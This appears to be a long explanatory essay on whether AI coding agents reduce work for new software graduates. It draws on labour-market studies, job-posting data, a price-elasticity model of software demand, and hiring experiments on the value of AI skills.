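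The choice of coding agent also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of quality and maintenance.

### How far agents have come

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months. Fixing the Phoenix bug would be well within that range.

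The models did worse on work that is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can mark the answer, which it can't do for a question like "is this what the clinics need?" Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

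Tasks in real jobs are also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection built on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The projection gives a task length of nearly 27 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google at an 80% success rate. The comparison exaggerates the gap if staff give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. Still, it suggests that AI can complete long tasks in a test and often fail at ordinary requests.

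Anthropic has gone further than most companies in using agents. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Infobae reported from the same filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times, which The Decoder reported with a warning that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Engineers are unlikely to have become five times as productive over one summer, so either Anthropic measured different things or the volume of code is no longer a good measure of output.

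The share of code that AI writes measures only execution. In the Phoenix example, the agent writes every line, so the software company could truthfully report that AI wrote all of its code, even though people still have a hand in six of the eight tasks. Anthropic's 90% figure is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as is the increase in the time its engineers spend directing and reviewing.

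Better evidence against them comes from inside the same company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its main conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. If deciding and delivering limited output as tightly as the release figures suggest, a company with this much extra code should have begun to reach that limit.

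Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling of progress is also small next to the growth in code, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although the two quantities are hard to compare. Their division describes the work of late 2026 well, but their prediction that better models won't shrink the outer layers much further looks less certain, particularly for small decisions and routine checking. Those are the parts of the outer layers that a company would most readily give to a beginner.

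### What employers now ask of juniors

Employers can respond to generative AI by advertising different jobs or by changing what a job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated these two responses for the whole US economy. They sampled 9.4 million of 188 million online job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and classify whether current generative AI could do each one substantially faster at the same quality. They combined the results into an exposure score for each advertisement instead of one for the whole occupation.

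Average exposure, the share of tasks in advertised jobs that AI could speed up, rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. The researchers divided the fall into changes in the mix of jobs advertised and changes in the tasks within each job. For example, suppose employers advertise 60 developer jobs and 40 support jobs, and AI could speed up 70% of the developers' tasks and 40% of the support workers'. The average is 58%. Later they advertise 40 developer jobs and 60 support jobs, the shares fall to 66% and 34%, and the average is 46.8%. Of the 11.2-point drop, 6 points come from the different mix of jobs, 4.8 from the changed tasks within each job, and 0.4 from both changing at once.

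From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the fall came from employers advertising different jobs, 39.5% from rewritten tasks within the same kinds of job, and 8.5% from the combination of the two. For senior jobs, about 71% came from the change in the mix of jobs advertised, while for junior jobs both the mix and the tasks changed substantially. Junior vacancies in 2025 were often for different kinds of job than in 2022, and they often listed different work even under the same title.

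Higher interest rates could explain part of the change in mix, but they don't obviously explain why employers would delete tasks that AI can do from jobs they still advertise. However, a company may rewrite an advertisement without changing what its employees do. Senior advertisements also had higher exposure on average than junior ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners' tasks. This is probably because the score counts tasks that AI helps with as well as those it takes over.

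These figures cover every field and stop in June 2025, before agents had spread far. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of the GitHub projects studied had adopted agents by February 2026. In computing, the clearest change in junior vacancies is still the demand for more years of experience. In September 2026, Nicholas Mattei of Tulane said that companies want graduates ready for something like middle management. This fits with the work agents leave to people, who specify tasks, check the results and answer for them as a manager would.

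Employers have changed their interviews in different ways. In June 2025 the design-software company Canva said it expected engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews, because its engineers use them every day. The same month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals. Both policies are more than a year old and may have changed. Candidates need to ask each employer whether it allows AI in interviews, and prepare to solve problems both with an agent and without one.

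## Whether cheaper software means more jobs for programmers

Coding agents have made software cheaper to write, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls. If they buy enough more, programmers could have more work even though each program takes fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because they regard software as highly "price elastic", meaning that a fall in its price brings a more than proportional rise in the amount people buy. They also think people will still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver, so more software should need more engineers. Commentators often call this effect the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption.

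History mostly supports the view that cheaper software means more jobs for programmers. The United States had almost no programmers around 1950 and has millions now, even though better tools let each of them do far more. Farming needed fewer workers as it became more productive, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to demand. People eat a roughly fixed number of calories, but the amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs something like a hundred million lines of code.

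Demand for some software may be limited, though, as it is for food. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that when AI helped developers produce more mobile apps, people didn't spend more time using them. Consumers have only so many hours a day for their phones. The two see much more room for growth in business software, because companies still do a lot of work by hand.

The opposing case is that agents will take over the deciding and checking as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of this kind in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), saying AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, suggested in February 2026 that the job title "software engineer" could be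 gone by the end of the year. As of December 2026, employers are still advertising for software engineers.

By May 2026 Amodei had begun leaning towards the Jevons argument, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported. But the five years in Amodei's warning run until 2030, and unemployment across the whole economy is weak evidence about beginners in one profession.

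People outside the profession may write the extra software instead, with lawyers building legal tools and accountants building accounting tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because the inventors of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL had similar hopes and skilled judgement turned out to be the hard part. They add that the distinction may be semantic, since people will spend more time getting computers to do new things whatever their job title. But the distinction matters to a computer science graduate who wants a programming job.

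### The arithmetic of cheaper software

A simple rule shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that programmers' time is the only cost of making software, and that competition passes every saving on to customers. AI then multiplies each programmer's output by a factor A, and the price falls to 1/A of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond. When the price falls to 1/A, they buy A^e times as much. The number of programmers needed is the amount of software divided by the output of each programmer, so it changes by a factor of

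A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

Cheaper software creates programming jobs if e, the price elasticity of demand for software, is above 1, and destroys them if e is below 1. At exactly 1, the number of jobs stays the same.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 programmers and each one's output doubles, so A = 2. If e = 0.5, customers buy 41% more software, but each unit takes half the labour, so the industry needs 707 programmers, 29% fewer. If e = 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much software and the industry needs 1,414 programmers, 41% more.

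Now suppose beginners did 20% of the work before AI and 14% after. These numbers are invented too, but the share of developer postings open to beginners has fallen by about as much since 2022.

| Price elasticity (e) | All programmers | Beginners, if their share stays at 20% | Beginners, if their share falls to 14% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 707 | 141 | 99 |
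| 1.0 | 1,000 | 200 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 1,414 | 283 | 198 |

Even in the optimistic case, a 41% rise in total demand only keeps the amount of work for beginners about flat. In the pessimistic case, beginners lose half their work. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the profession as a whole while new graduates see no benefit.

The rule's assumptions matter as much as the value of e. Companies may keep part of the saving as profit, and AI tools cost money to run, so the price of software may fall by less than the labor cost of making it. If output per programmer doubles but the price falls by only a third, then with e = 1.5 customers buy 84% more software and the industry needs 8% fewer programmers, even though demand is elastic.

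A is also the gain on the whole job, which is at most 43% for a developer who used to spend 30% of the week writing code. With A = 1.43, employment falls by 16% if e is 0.5 and rises by 20% if e is 1.5. So if people remain the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, both the possible job losses and the job growth they hope for are smaller.

Finally, the rule assumes that every piece of software takes some human time. If agents could do the whole job, demand could grow a hundredfold without creating any programming jobs. If demand is elastic, employment would keep rising until shortly before that point, so rising employment today wouldn't prove the pessimists wrong.

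### Coder employment since ChatGPT

Nobody has a good estimate of e for software, but employment figures give some idea of which effect has been stronger so far. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, covers workers of all ages whose jobs involve a lot of programming.

Crane and Soto used O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5, and set the cutoff at 2.76. Programmers, database administrators, web developers and, less obviously, physicists are above it. Managers of computer systems fall just below, at 2.75. O*NET doesn't rate software developers, and an estimate based on its list of their tasks was low because the list hardly mentions coding. Crane and Soto included them anyway after reading the job descriptions that developers had written on Census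 forms. The resulting group made up about 3.7% of US workers in 2022.

In monthly survey data, this group grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown by about 1% a year since. In the industries where coders are most concentrated, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

The slowdown could simply reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. Suppose 50 coders work at software firms and 50 at banks, and other employment grows by 4% at the software firms and falls by 2% at the banks. If coders had kept pace, there would be 52 at the software firms and 49 at the banks, or 101 in all. If there are only 98, the shortfall of three comes from something that affected coders in particular.

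After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since November 2022 than before. The slowdown is similar in industries with many coders and in those with few, which suggests that neither the end of the technology boom nor the 2022 tax change on software research fully explains it. When Crane and Soto ran the same test on the jobs least exposed to AI, they generally found no significant change.

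Over three years, 3% a year adds up to about 500,000 coding jobs that might otherwise exist (5.8 million × 0.97³ is about 5.3 million). Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs destroyed by AI. Many of these people will have found other work, some of it in management or other jobs that now use coding skills. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere, and firms may have hired less because they expected productivity gains they had not yet seen.

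The size of the effect depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter or a half larger or smaller, the estimated slowdown was between 1.2 and 2.8 points, and many of their results were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers raised the estimate to 4.2 points. Three points is a reasonable central figure, but the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

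The timing is also unclear. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which would be consistent with a gradual response to AI. But a statistical test for sudden changes in trend finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that this date reflects both the end of the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT, but say their data are too noisy to be sure.

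A more important limitation for the elasticity argument is that their method treats an industry's growth as unrelated to the technology it adopts. They tried the method on bank tellers, whose numbers stayed flat from about 1980 although cash machines took over much of their work. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which, together with changes in regulation, led banks to open more branches. The method correctly shows tellers losing ground within a growing industry, but it doesn't attribute any of that growth to the machines. Similarly, if AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand as a result, the method counts the expansion as ordinary industry growth.

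The unadjusted growth rate is therefore the better test of the optimists' claim. Employment of coders has grown about 1% a year, roughly in line with private employment as a whole (0.8%). Before ChatGPT, it grew several times faster. Coding employment is still growing, but it has not yet had the boom that elastic demand would bring. Crane and Soto expect the boom, if there is one, to take longer, because businesses need time to find uses for cheap software.

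Narayanan and Kapoor think programmer employment is healthier than Crane and Soto's study suggests, because the study can't capture self-employment and AI has made it easier to start a business. They are probably right that the study misses some self-employed coders, but they may overstate the problem. The household survey that Crane and Soto used asks about self-employed people, and Crane and Soto don't mention excluding them. But they scale their totals to a count of company payrolls, which omits the self-employed. A programmer who founds a company may also be recorded in the survey as its chief executive, and so not be counted as a coder despite still writing code all day.

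### The recovery in job postings

Software job postings have picked up since coding agents arrived. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site, found that US software development postings rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the other large, rich economies that Indeed studied, though not in Germany or France.

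Indeed's comparison seems to begin near a low point, which makes the recovery look a little stronger. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the St. Louis Fed's copy of the same index, stood at 66 on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks before Claude Code's release, with February 2020 as 100. By 1 May 2026 it had risen 9%, to 72. In June, software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while total postings had returned to about theirs.

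Indeed's economists also found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026 but recovered the most in the final year. They suggest that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them. That may be true, but the occupations that fell furthest also had the most room to recover, whatever the cause.

The growth in software job postings is less encouraging for beginners when broken down by type of role. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37% (some jobs are in both groups). Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, told CNBC that businesses still need developers to supervise automated coding and to guide clients through new technology, according to Tech Times UK. Neither task seems suited to someone just starting out.

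More job postings have not yet led to more hiring. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) combines figures from two data companies. Engineering openings at technology companies worldwide grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but in November 2026 they were only 2.5% higher than a year earlier and lower than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%.

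Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to hire. But companies might just as well be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and the comparison is imperfect because it sets worldwide openings against American hires. Even so, the fall in hires matters more to a graduate than the recovery in postings.

### Small companies and companies outside software

Most developers do not work for software companies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, computer systems design firms, which mostly do contract work for other businesses, employed the largest share of developers in 2025, at 29%. Finance and insurance employed 11%, software publishers 10% and manufacturers 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect in-house teams outside the software industry to become more important. They mention investors who buy dental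 practices or accounting firms and put engineers inside them, an approach they say may turn out to be hype.

There are some signs of such a shift. *AI-driven hiring rises despite major tech layoffs* (Tilo, 2026) reported in June that tech workers were moving from a handful of large providers into the broader economy. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the latest official figures, for October, put the job openings rate at 4.6%, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. Those two sectors include the banks and contract firms that employ many developers, but they also employ lawyers and accountants. The hiring rate didn't rise along with openings.

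It is much less clear whether these employers hire beginners. There is little data on small firms, and a company hiring its only programmer has good reason to want an experienced one. These employers also pay less. In May 2025 the median developer earned $164,550 at software publishers and roughly $132,000 to $136,000 in the other large industries, though even the lower figures are far above what most graduates earn.

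### Start-ups with fewer beginners

If cheap software leads to many new companies, those companies might hire the graduates that established ones turn away. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, tested this on 94,789 US start-ups that opened between 2018 and 2021 and had 11 employees on average. They calculated the share of each start-up's work that generative AI could do, based on the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT's release, and compared start-ups with high and low shares.

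Employment at a start-up whose work was fully exposed to AI fell by 8% relative to one with no exposure. No real company is at either extreme, and the average exposure was 31%, so the implied loss at a typical start-up is about 2.5%, or a quarter of one job. The cuts fell mainly on junior staff and on people who carried out plans made by others, and they began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. That is very fast for an effect of AI, but employment at exposed and unexposed start-ups had followed similar trends until then.

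Unlike the large companies that bought Copilot, the start-ups shrank mainly because people left or lost their jobs rather than because hiring slowed. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find work, and many ended up in lower-paid jobs. The largest reductions came at companies whose founders could code. The exposed start-ups also produced more code and were more likely to win investment. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, told UNC Kenan-Flagler, her business school, that "with generative AI, startups are both leaner and successful."

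In the industries and states most exposed to AI, 6% more start-ups were founded, but the average start-up had 4% fewer employees, so total start-up employment hardly changed. The share of jobs that were senior or managerial rose by half a percentage point. For start-ups, extra demand seems to have roughly offset the labour saved, as it would if the elasticity of demand were about 1, though beginners lost out slightly.

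Start-ups built around AI from the beginning had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups of the same industry and age, according to *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), which studied companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator and others backed by venture capital between 2020 and 2024. Engineers' share of staff was 13% larger in the AI-based companies, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% smaller.

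Multiplying the differences gives a rough estimate of jobs per company. An AI-native start-up has about 15% fewer engineers than its counterpart (0.75 × 1.13 = 0.85) and about 36% fewer entry-level workers (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64). It would take over 50% more start-ups to employ as many beginners as before. The entry-level group covers every kind of work, including sales and support, so the gap may be smaller for beginners in engineering.

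Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally. Kim and Koning think AI-native firms need fewer people mainly because they sell AI as part of the product. For example, a company that sells AI tutoring doesn't employ many tutors. They caution that smaller firms don't necessarily mean fewer jobs in total and that their findings are correlations, according to Human Resources Director's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Founders who want a small, experienced team may also be the ones most drawn to AI.

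### Official projections

The US government still expects the number of developers to grow, but by less than it previously projected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had projected growth of 15.8%, or 267,700 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. In August 2026 it projected 10%, or 174,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. That is still three times the rate for all occupations, and is about 1% a year, much like the recent growth that Crane and Soto found among coders. The bureau expects the number of testers to grow by 6%. It expects the number of computer programmers, whom it counts separately, to fall by 7.3%, according to its figures on the site Wagedex.

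The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, so it doesn't forecast what AI will do. According to a technical note, the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. The projections also assume full employment in 2035, so they can't show a surplus of programmers. They are a fair guide to what would happen if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, but Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether it will.

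The bureau also expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers. About 18,500 of them come from growth, and the rest, more than four in five, come from replacing people who retire or move to other occupations. Employers may never advertise some of those replacement jobs to beginners if they would rather promote from within or give the work to an AI agent.

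## The case for AI fluency

If companies give routine coding to agents, new graduates can respond by learning to work well with agents. Colleges and AI companies often recommend this as "AI skills", but the phrase covers three different abilities: using AI tools, supervising coding agents, and building products on AI models.

For example, at the company that sells appointment software to physiotherapy clinics, a developer who asks a chatbot to explain how the program handles dates is using a tool. Another developer supervises an agent by giving it the Phoenix bug, reading its plan, and stopping it before it moves appointments that receptionists have already corrected by hand. A third builds on a model by adding a feature that uses a language model to draft replies to patients, and measuring how often the drafts are wrong.

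AI fluency usually means using AI tools and supervising agents. Most people can learn the basics of the tools in weeks, whereas building on AI models takes programming, statistics and some machine learning. Most advice to graduates is about using tools and supervising agents, but most evidence on pay and hiring is about building on models or doesn't separate the three skills.

### Why it might favour beginners

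Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software consultancy, used an agent to convert a large, awkward data set for a friend. He wrote in the New York Times that he would once have charged $350,000 for the job, a price that assumed a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months (quoted in Willison, 2026). With a $200-a-month Claude subscription, Ford wrote, "I can do hundreds of thousands of dollars worth of work for fun", at least when his prompts work out. If one person can do what took a team of four, a beginner who is good with agents has far more to offer an employer than a beginner did in 2021.

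Beginners may also have fewer habits to drop. Willison quotes the programmer Les Orchard, who sees a divide between developers who let AI write their code and those who insist on writing it by hand. Someone who learned to program with these tools has less reason to resent them. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether new graduates adapt faster than developers with ten years' experience.

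### Smaller firms that want someone to introduce AI

The most concrete support comes from employers outside the technology industry. Jack Zemke told Hollingsworth and Forster of the Associated Press that the man who recruited him as an AI "evangelist" admitted his firm was not on top of trends, but said "we know that AI is becoming a big thing". Zemke got the job with a search tool he had built, but the firm wanted him to persuade other people to use AI, which mostly requires knowing the tools and explaining them well. He says people in the jobs now on offer are expected to "jump in and kind of operate on the frontier".

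Colleges are adding training in AI tools and trying out internships designed around particular businesses. At Georgia Tech, professors studied what AT&T needed and then gave students a month of preparation for internships there. The college plans to expand the program as "Bootcamp to Industry". The program seems to be as much about fitting students to one employer as about AI.

It is hard to tell how many jobs like Zemke's exist. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025, revised October 2026) studied a sample of ten million US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. By the end of 2025, about 3% of small and medium-sized firms' advertisements mentioned an AI skill, roughly three times the share before ChatGPT. The share was about 7% among the large companies in the S&P 500. The paper also cites OECD figures showing that firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI at less than a third of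 the rate of large firms. Many small firms could therefore still be introduced to AI, but few of their advertisements mention AI skills. Some jobs introducing AI to small firms, like Zemke's, may never be advertised.

### What advertisements pay for AI skills

Job advertisements that mention AI skills offer higher pay. Castaneda and colleagues put the difference at almost 30% by the end of 2025, up from roughly 15–20% before ChatGPT, after allowing for industry, education, experience, state and date. In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2025) estimated a premium for AI skills of about 23% in the UK, larger than the premium for a master's degree.

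Both estimates are mainly about building AI systems. Castaneda and colleagues counted an advertisement as an AI job if it mentioned at least one of 279 AI and machine-learning skills. A premium for machine-learning engineers is weak evidence of what an employer would pay a graduate who is quick with a coding agent. Also, only about 36% of the advertisements gave a salary.

The premium may also reflect the kind of firm that asks for AI skills. Suppose a consultancy that builds systems for banks and a small agency that builds websites share the same industry code, and neither pays developers more for AI skills. If the consultancy pays all its developers more than the agency does and asks for AI skills more often, a comparison within that industry code would still show a premium.

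| Firm | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Other advertisements | Salary in every advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank consultancy | 40 | 60 | $150,000 |
| Website agency | 10 | 90 | $100,000 |

Advertisements that ask for AI skills offer an average salary of $140,000, compared with $120,000 for the others, a premium of 17%. But a developer at either firm would gain nothing by learning AI. The premium appears only because the better-paying firm asks for AI skills more often. The headline estimate of almost 30% doesn't adjust for the individual firm or the occupation, so it mixes any benefit of AI skills with pay differences between firms and between occupations.

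Studies with closer comparisons still find a premium. Castaneda and colleagues cite one that found higher pay for AI skills within the same firm and within the same job title. Another, from the UK, found about 9% more pay for listed AI and cybersecurity skills. That figure seems a better guide to the skill's own value than 30%, though it isn't specific to beginners either.

For beginners in software, the number of jobs matters more than the premium. Westby, Modestino and Cheng define junior jobs as those asking for three years of experience or less. They found that between October 2022 and October 2024, junior software advertisements asking for AI or machine-learning skills fell from 1,915 a month to 1,029, or 46%. (The paper gives the fall as 86.1%, which is the difference divided by the later number.) Senior ones fell only from 4,338 to 3,934, so juniors' share of these openings dropped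 from 31% to 21%.

Employers who still advertised junior jobs put more weight on communication, problem solving and attention to detail. Westby and colleagues conclude that AI-specific skills did not broadly protect entry-level openings. But they counted skills for building AI systems, and their data end before agents came into wide use, so the result doesn't rule out a premium for people who supervise agents well.

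### Experiments with the same applicant

An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing different firms. Researchers show employers two versions of the same applicant, one with AI skills and one without, so any difference in response must come from the skills.

For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) ran a hiring experiment in August and September 2025 with 1,725 people who had hired staff, nearly all in the UK and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose one candidate from each pair to interview. Some CVs listed no AI skills, some only claimed them, and some backed the claim with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

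Recruiters choosing between two software engineers picked one who merely claimed AI skills about 60% of the time and one with a LinkedIn certificate about 71% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. Across all three occupations in the study, however, certificates added little to a plain claim. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose the AI-skilled engineer nearly 75% of the time, while those who used it monthly or never chose the two candidates almost equally. Graduates hoping to introduce AI at firms that have barely tried it may therefore find that the person reading their CV doesn't value their AI skills.

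This experiment is the best evidence that AI skills currently help an applicant, but it overstates the advantage a new graduate can expect. The candidates were about 32 and had some work experience. Recruiters also had to pick somebody from every pair, whereas a real employer can reject both. The advantage disappears if both candidates list AI skills, because each then has a 50% chance of being picked. The software CVs mixed all three meanings of AI skills, from AI-assisted debugging to connecting applications to language models, so the experiment can't show which one recruiters wanted. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the experiment.

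Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) ran the more realistic test in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*. They sent 1,185 applications to real UK vacancies for entry-level jobs asking for at most a year of experience, and added advanced AI qualifications to a random half of the applications. Overall, the qualifications made no statistically significant difference to the number of replies.

Engineering and marketing were exceptions. In engineering, 20% of applicants with the AI qualification got a positive reply, against 8% of those without. In marketing the figures were 24% and 12%. The qualification had no significant effect in IT, the field closest to programming. The economics blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) warns against reading much into these results, because researchers who test many groups will find some differences by chance. With six job categories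 and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four. Each group also had only about 100 applications, so the gap in engineering is about a dozen replies.

Firpo and colleagues sent their applications in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they tested qualifications in building and could not have tested supervision of agents. Their applicants are the right group for this question, but the experiment is too old. The one by Stephany and colleagues is recent enough but used a different group of applicants. Taking the two together, I think the gain for a 2026 graduate is well below 60 to 40.

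### Whether the skill stays scarce

Employers pay extra for a skill only while it is hard to find, and using AI tools looks easy to learn. In September 2025 OpenAI announced certificates in AI fluency, aiming to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, according to The State of AI. That would be about 6% of the US labour force. A certificate held by so many applicants for office jobs would hardly distinguish one graduate from another, though not having one might still count against an applicant.

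The tools also change quickly, and agents can complete increasingly long tasks. Much of what a student learns about getting good code from one model will be useless by graduation. But experienced developers have to relearn the tools just as often, so a newcomer is not far behind on that part of the job.

Pay data so far show no sign of an oversupply of AI skills. Castaneda and colleagues find that the pay premium for these skills rose while the share of US job advertisements asking for them grew from 1–1.5% to nearly 3.5%. Bone and colleagues find that the premium is higher in occupations with more demand for AI skills. Demand has apparently grown faster than supply. But this evidence is mostly about building AI systems, and people with specialised AI skills are still only about 1% of the workforce, according to OECD figures. A skill that millions of people can pick up by using a chatbot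 is unlikely to be as scarce.

A pay premium for AI fluency might disappear as competition for work grows. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that jobs more exposed to generative AI paid more where competition was mild, but that the gain shrank and then became a loss as competition increased. The study measures what AI could do in a job rather than how well workers use it, so it is only a hint about the value of fluency.

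### Beginners and experienced rivals with the same tools

In most experiments, AI helps less experienced workers more than experienced ones. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, summarises several of these experiments, including one on more than 5,000 customer-support agents. With AI, less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues an hour, while the most experienced agents got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Lichtinger also warns that such experiments leave out several of the ways AI affects how pay is distributed among workers.

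An invented example shows why AI can help beginners more than seniors without making employers more likely to hire them. Suppose a beginner does half as much as a senior developer, and AI then raises the beginner's output by 60% and the senior's by 20%. The beginner now does two-thirds as much as the senior. In early 2026 advertised pay for beginners was also about two-thirds of senior pay, so the two would be equally good value. But if checking the beginner's work takes a tenth of the senior's time, the beginner's net contribution falls to 57% of the senior's output, and the senior is better value again. An employer with no tasks left that suit a beginner won't make the comparison at all. At the companies that bought Copilot, junior hiring fell even though experiments suggest that juniors gain the most speed from such tools.

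Older applicants can also benefit from showing AI skills. When Stephany and colleagues paired software engineers of about 60 with ones of about 32, recruiters chose the older candidate 38% of the time. That rose to between 44% and 50% when the older candidate had an AI certificate from a company or university. The two groups had similar amounts of relevant experience, so this doesn't show how a beginner would do against a veteran.

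Ford's data set is a better example of an experienced person's advantage than of a beginner's. He had priced such projects for a living, so he knew what the finished work should include and could tell whether anything was missing. A new graduate with the same agent would be much less able to tell when it had gone wrong.

### AI-written applications

Graduates have to convince an employer that they have these skills before they can use them on the job, and AI has made written claims less convincing. A tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant had made some effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to an AI cover-letter tool helped freelancers send better-tailored letters and get more callbacks. But if everyone can send a tailored letter, an employer learns little from one.

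Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates a market where employers cannot tell from written proposals who made an effort, so good candidates can no longer stand out through their writing. The most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often, according to figures reported by Recruiting News Network.

O'Bannon's *AI-Written Applications Are Now the #2 Red Flag in Hiring* reports that nearly half of 1,500 US hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius called heavily AI-generated materials a red flag, although most of them use AI to screen applicants. Resume Genius sells help with résumés, so it has an interest in the result. The programmer Tom MacWright, whom Willison quotes, describes applicants whose letter, portfolio site and GitHub projects all came from a language model. He wrote that such a résumé "tells me nothing about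 this person" except which tools they use. Applications like these show only the part of AI fluency that anyone can have.

Employers may look for evidence that is harder to produce with generative AI. *Better Together* (2025) describes two randomised experiments in which recruiters also saw reports from structured interviews conducted by AI. They picked candidates with weaker résumés but stronger skills in the interview. Clients may instead care less about who does the work. According to UX Tigers, a UCLA study of 2.26 million freelance contracts found that clients give less weight to skills, credentials and reputation in work that AI can do. Freelance clients buy finished work rather than hire an employee, so the finding may not apply to hiring.

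Graduates would probably benefit from building something and being ready to explain it in person, as Zemke did. The explanation may matter more than the code, because an agent could have written all of it. Hack Your Summer, a four-week programme that Willison describes, helps students without internships produce public work they can show employers.

### Supervising agents as a skill

Defenders of AI fluency can answer much of this by saying that critics confuse supervising agents with using a chatbot. Supervision, they argue, takes judgement about how to divide a task, when to interrupt, what to test and whether to accept the result, so someone who does it well is not interchangeable with everyone who has a certificate.

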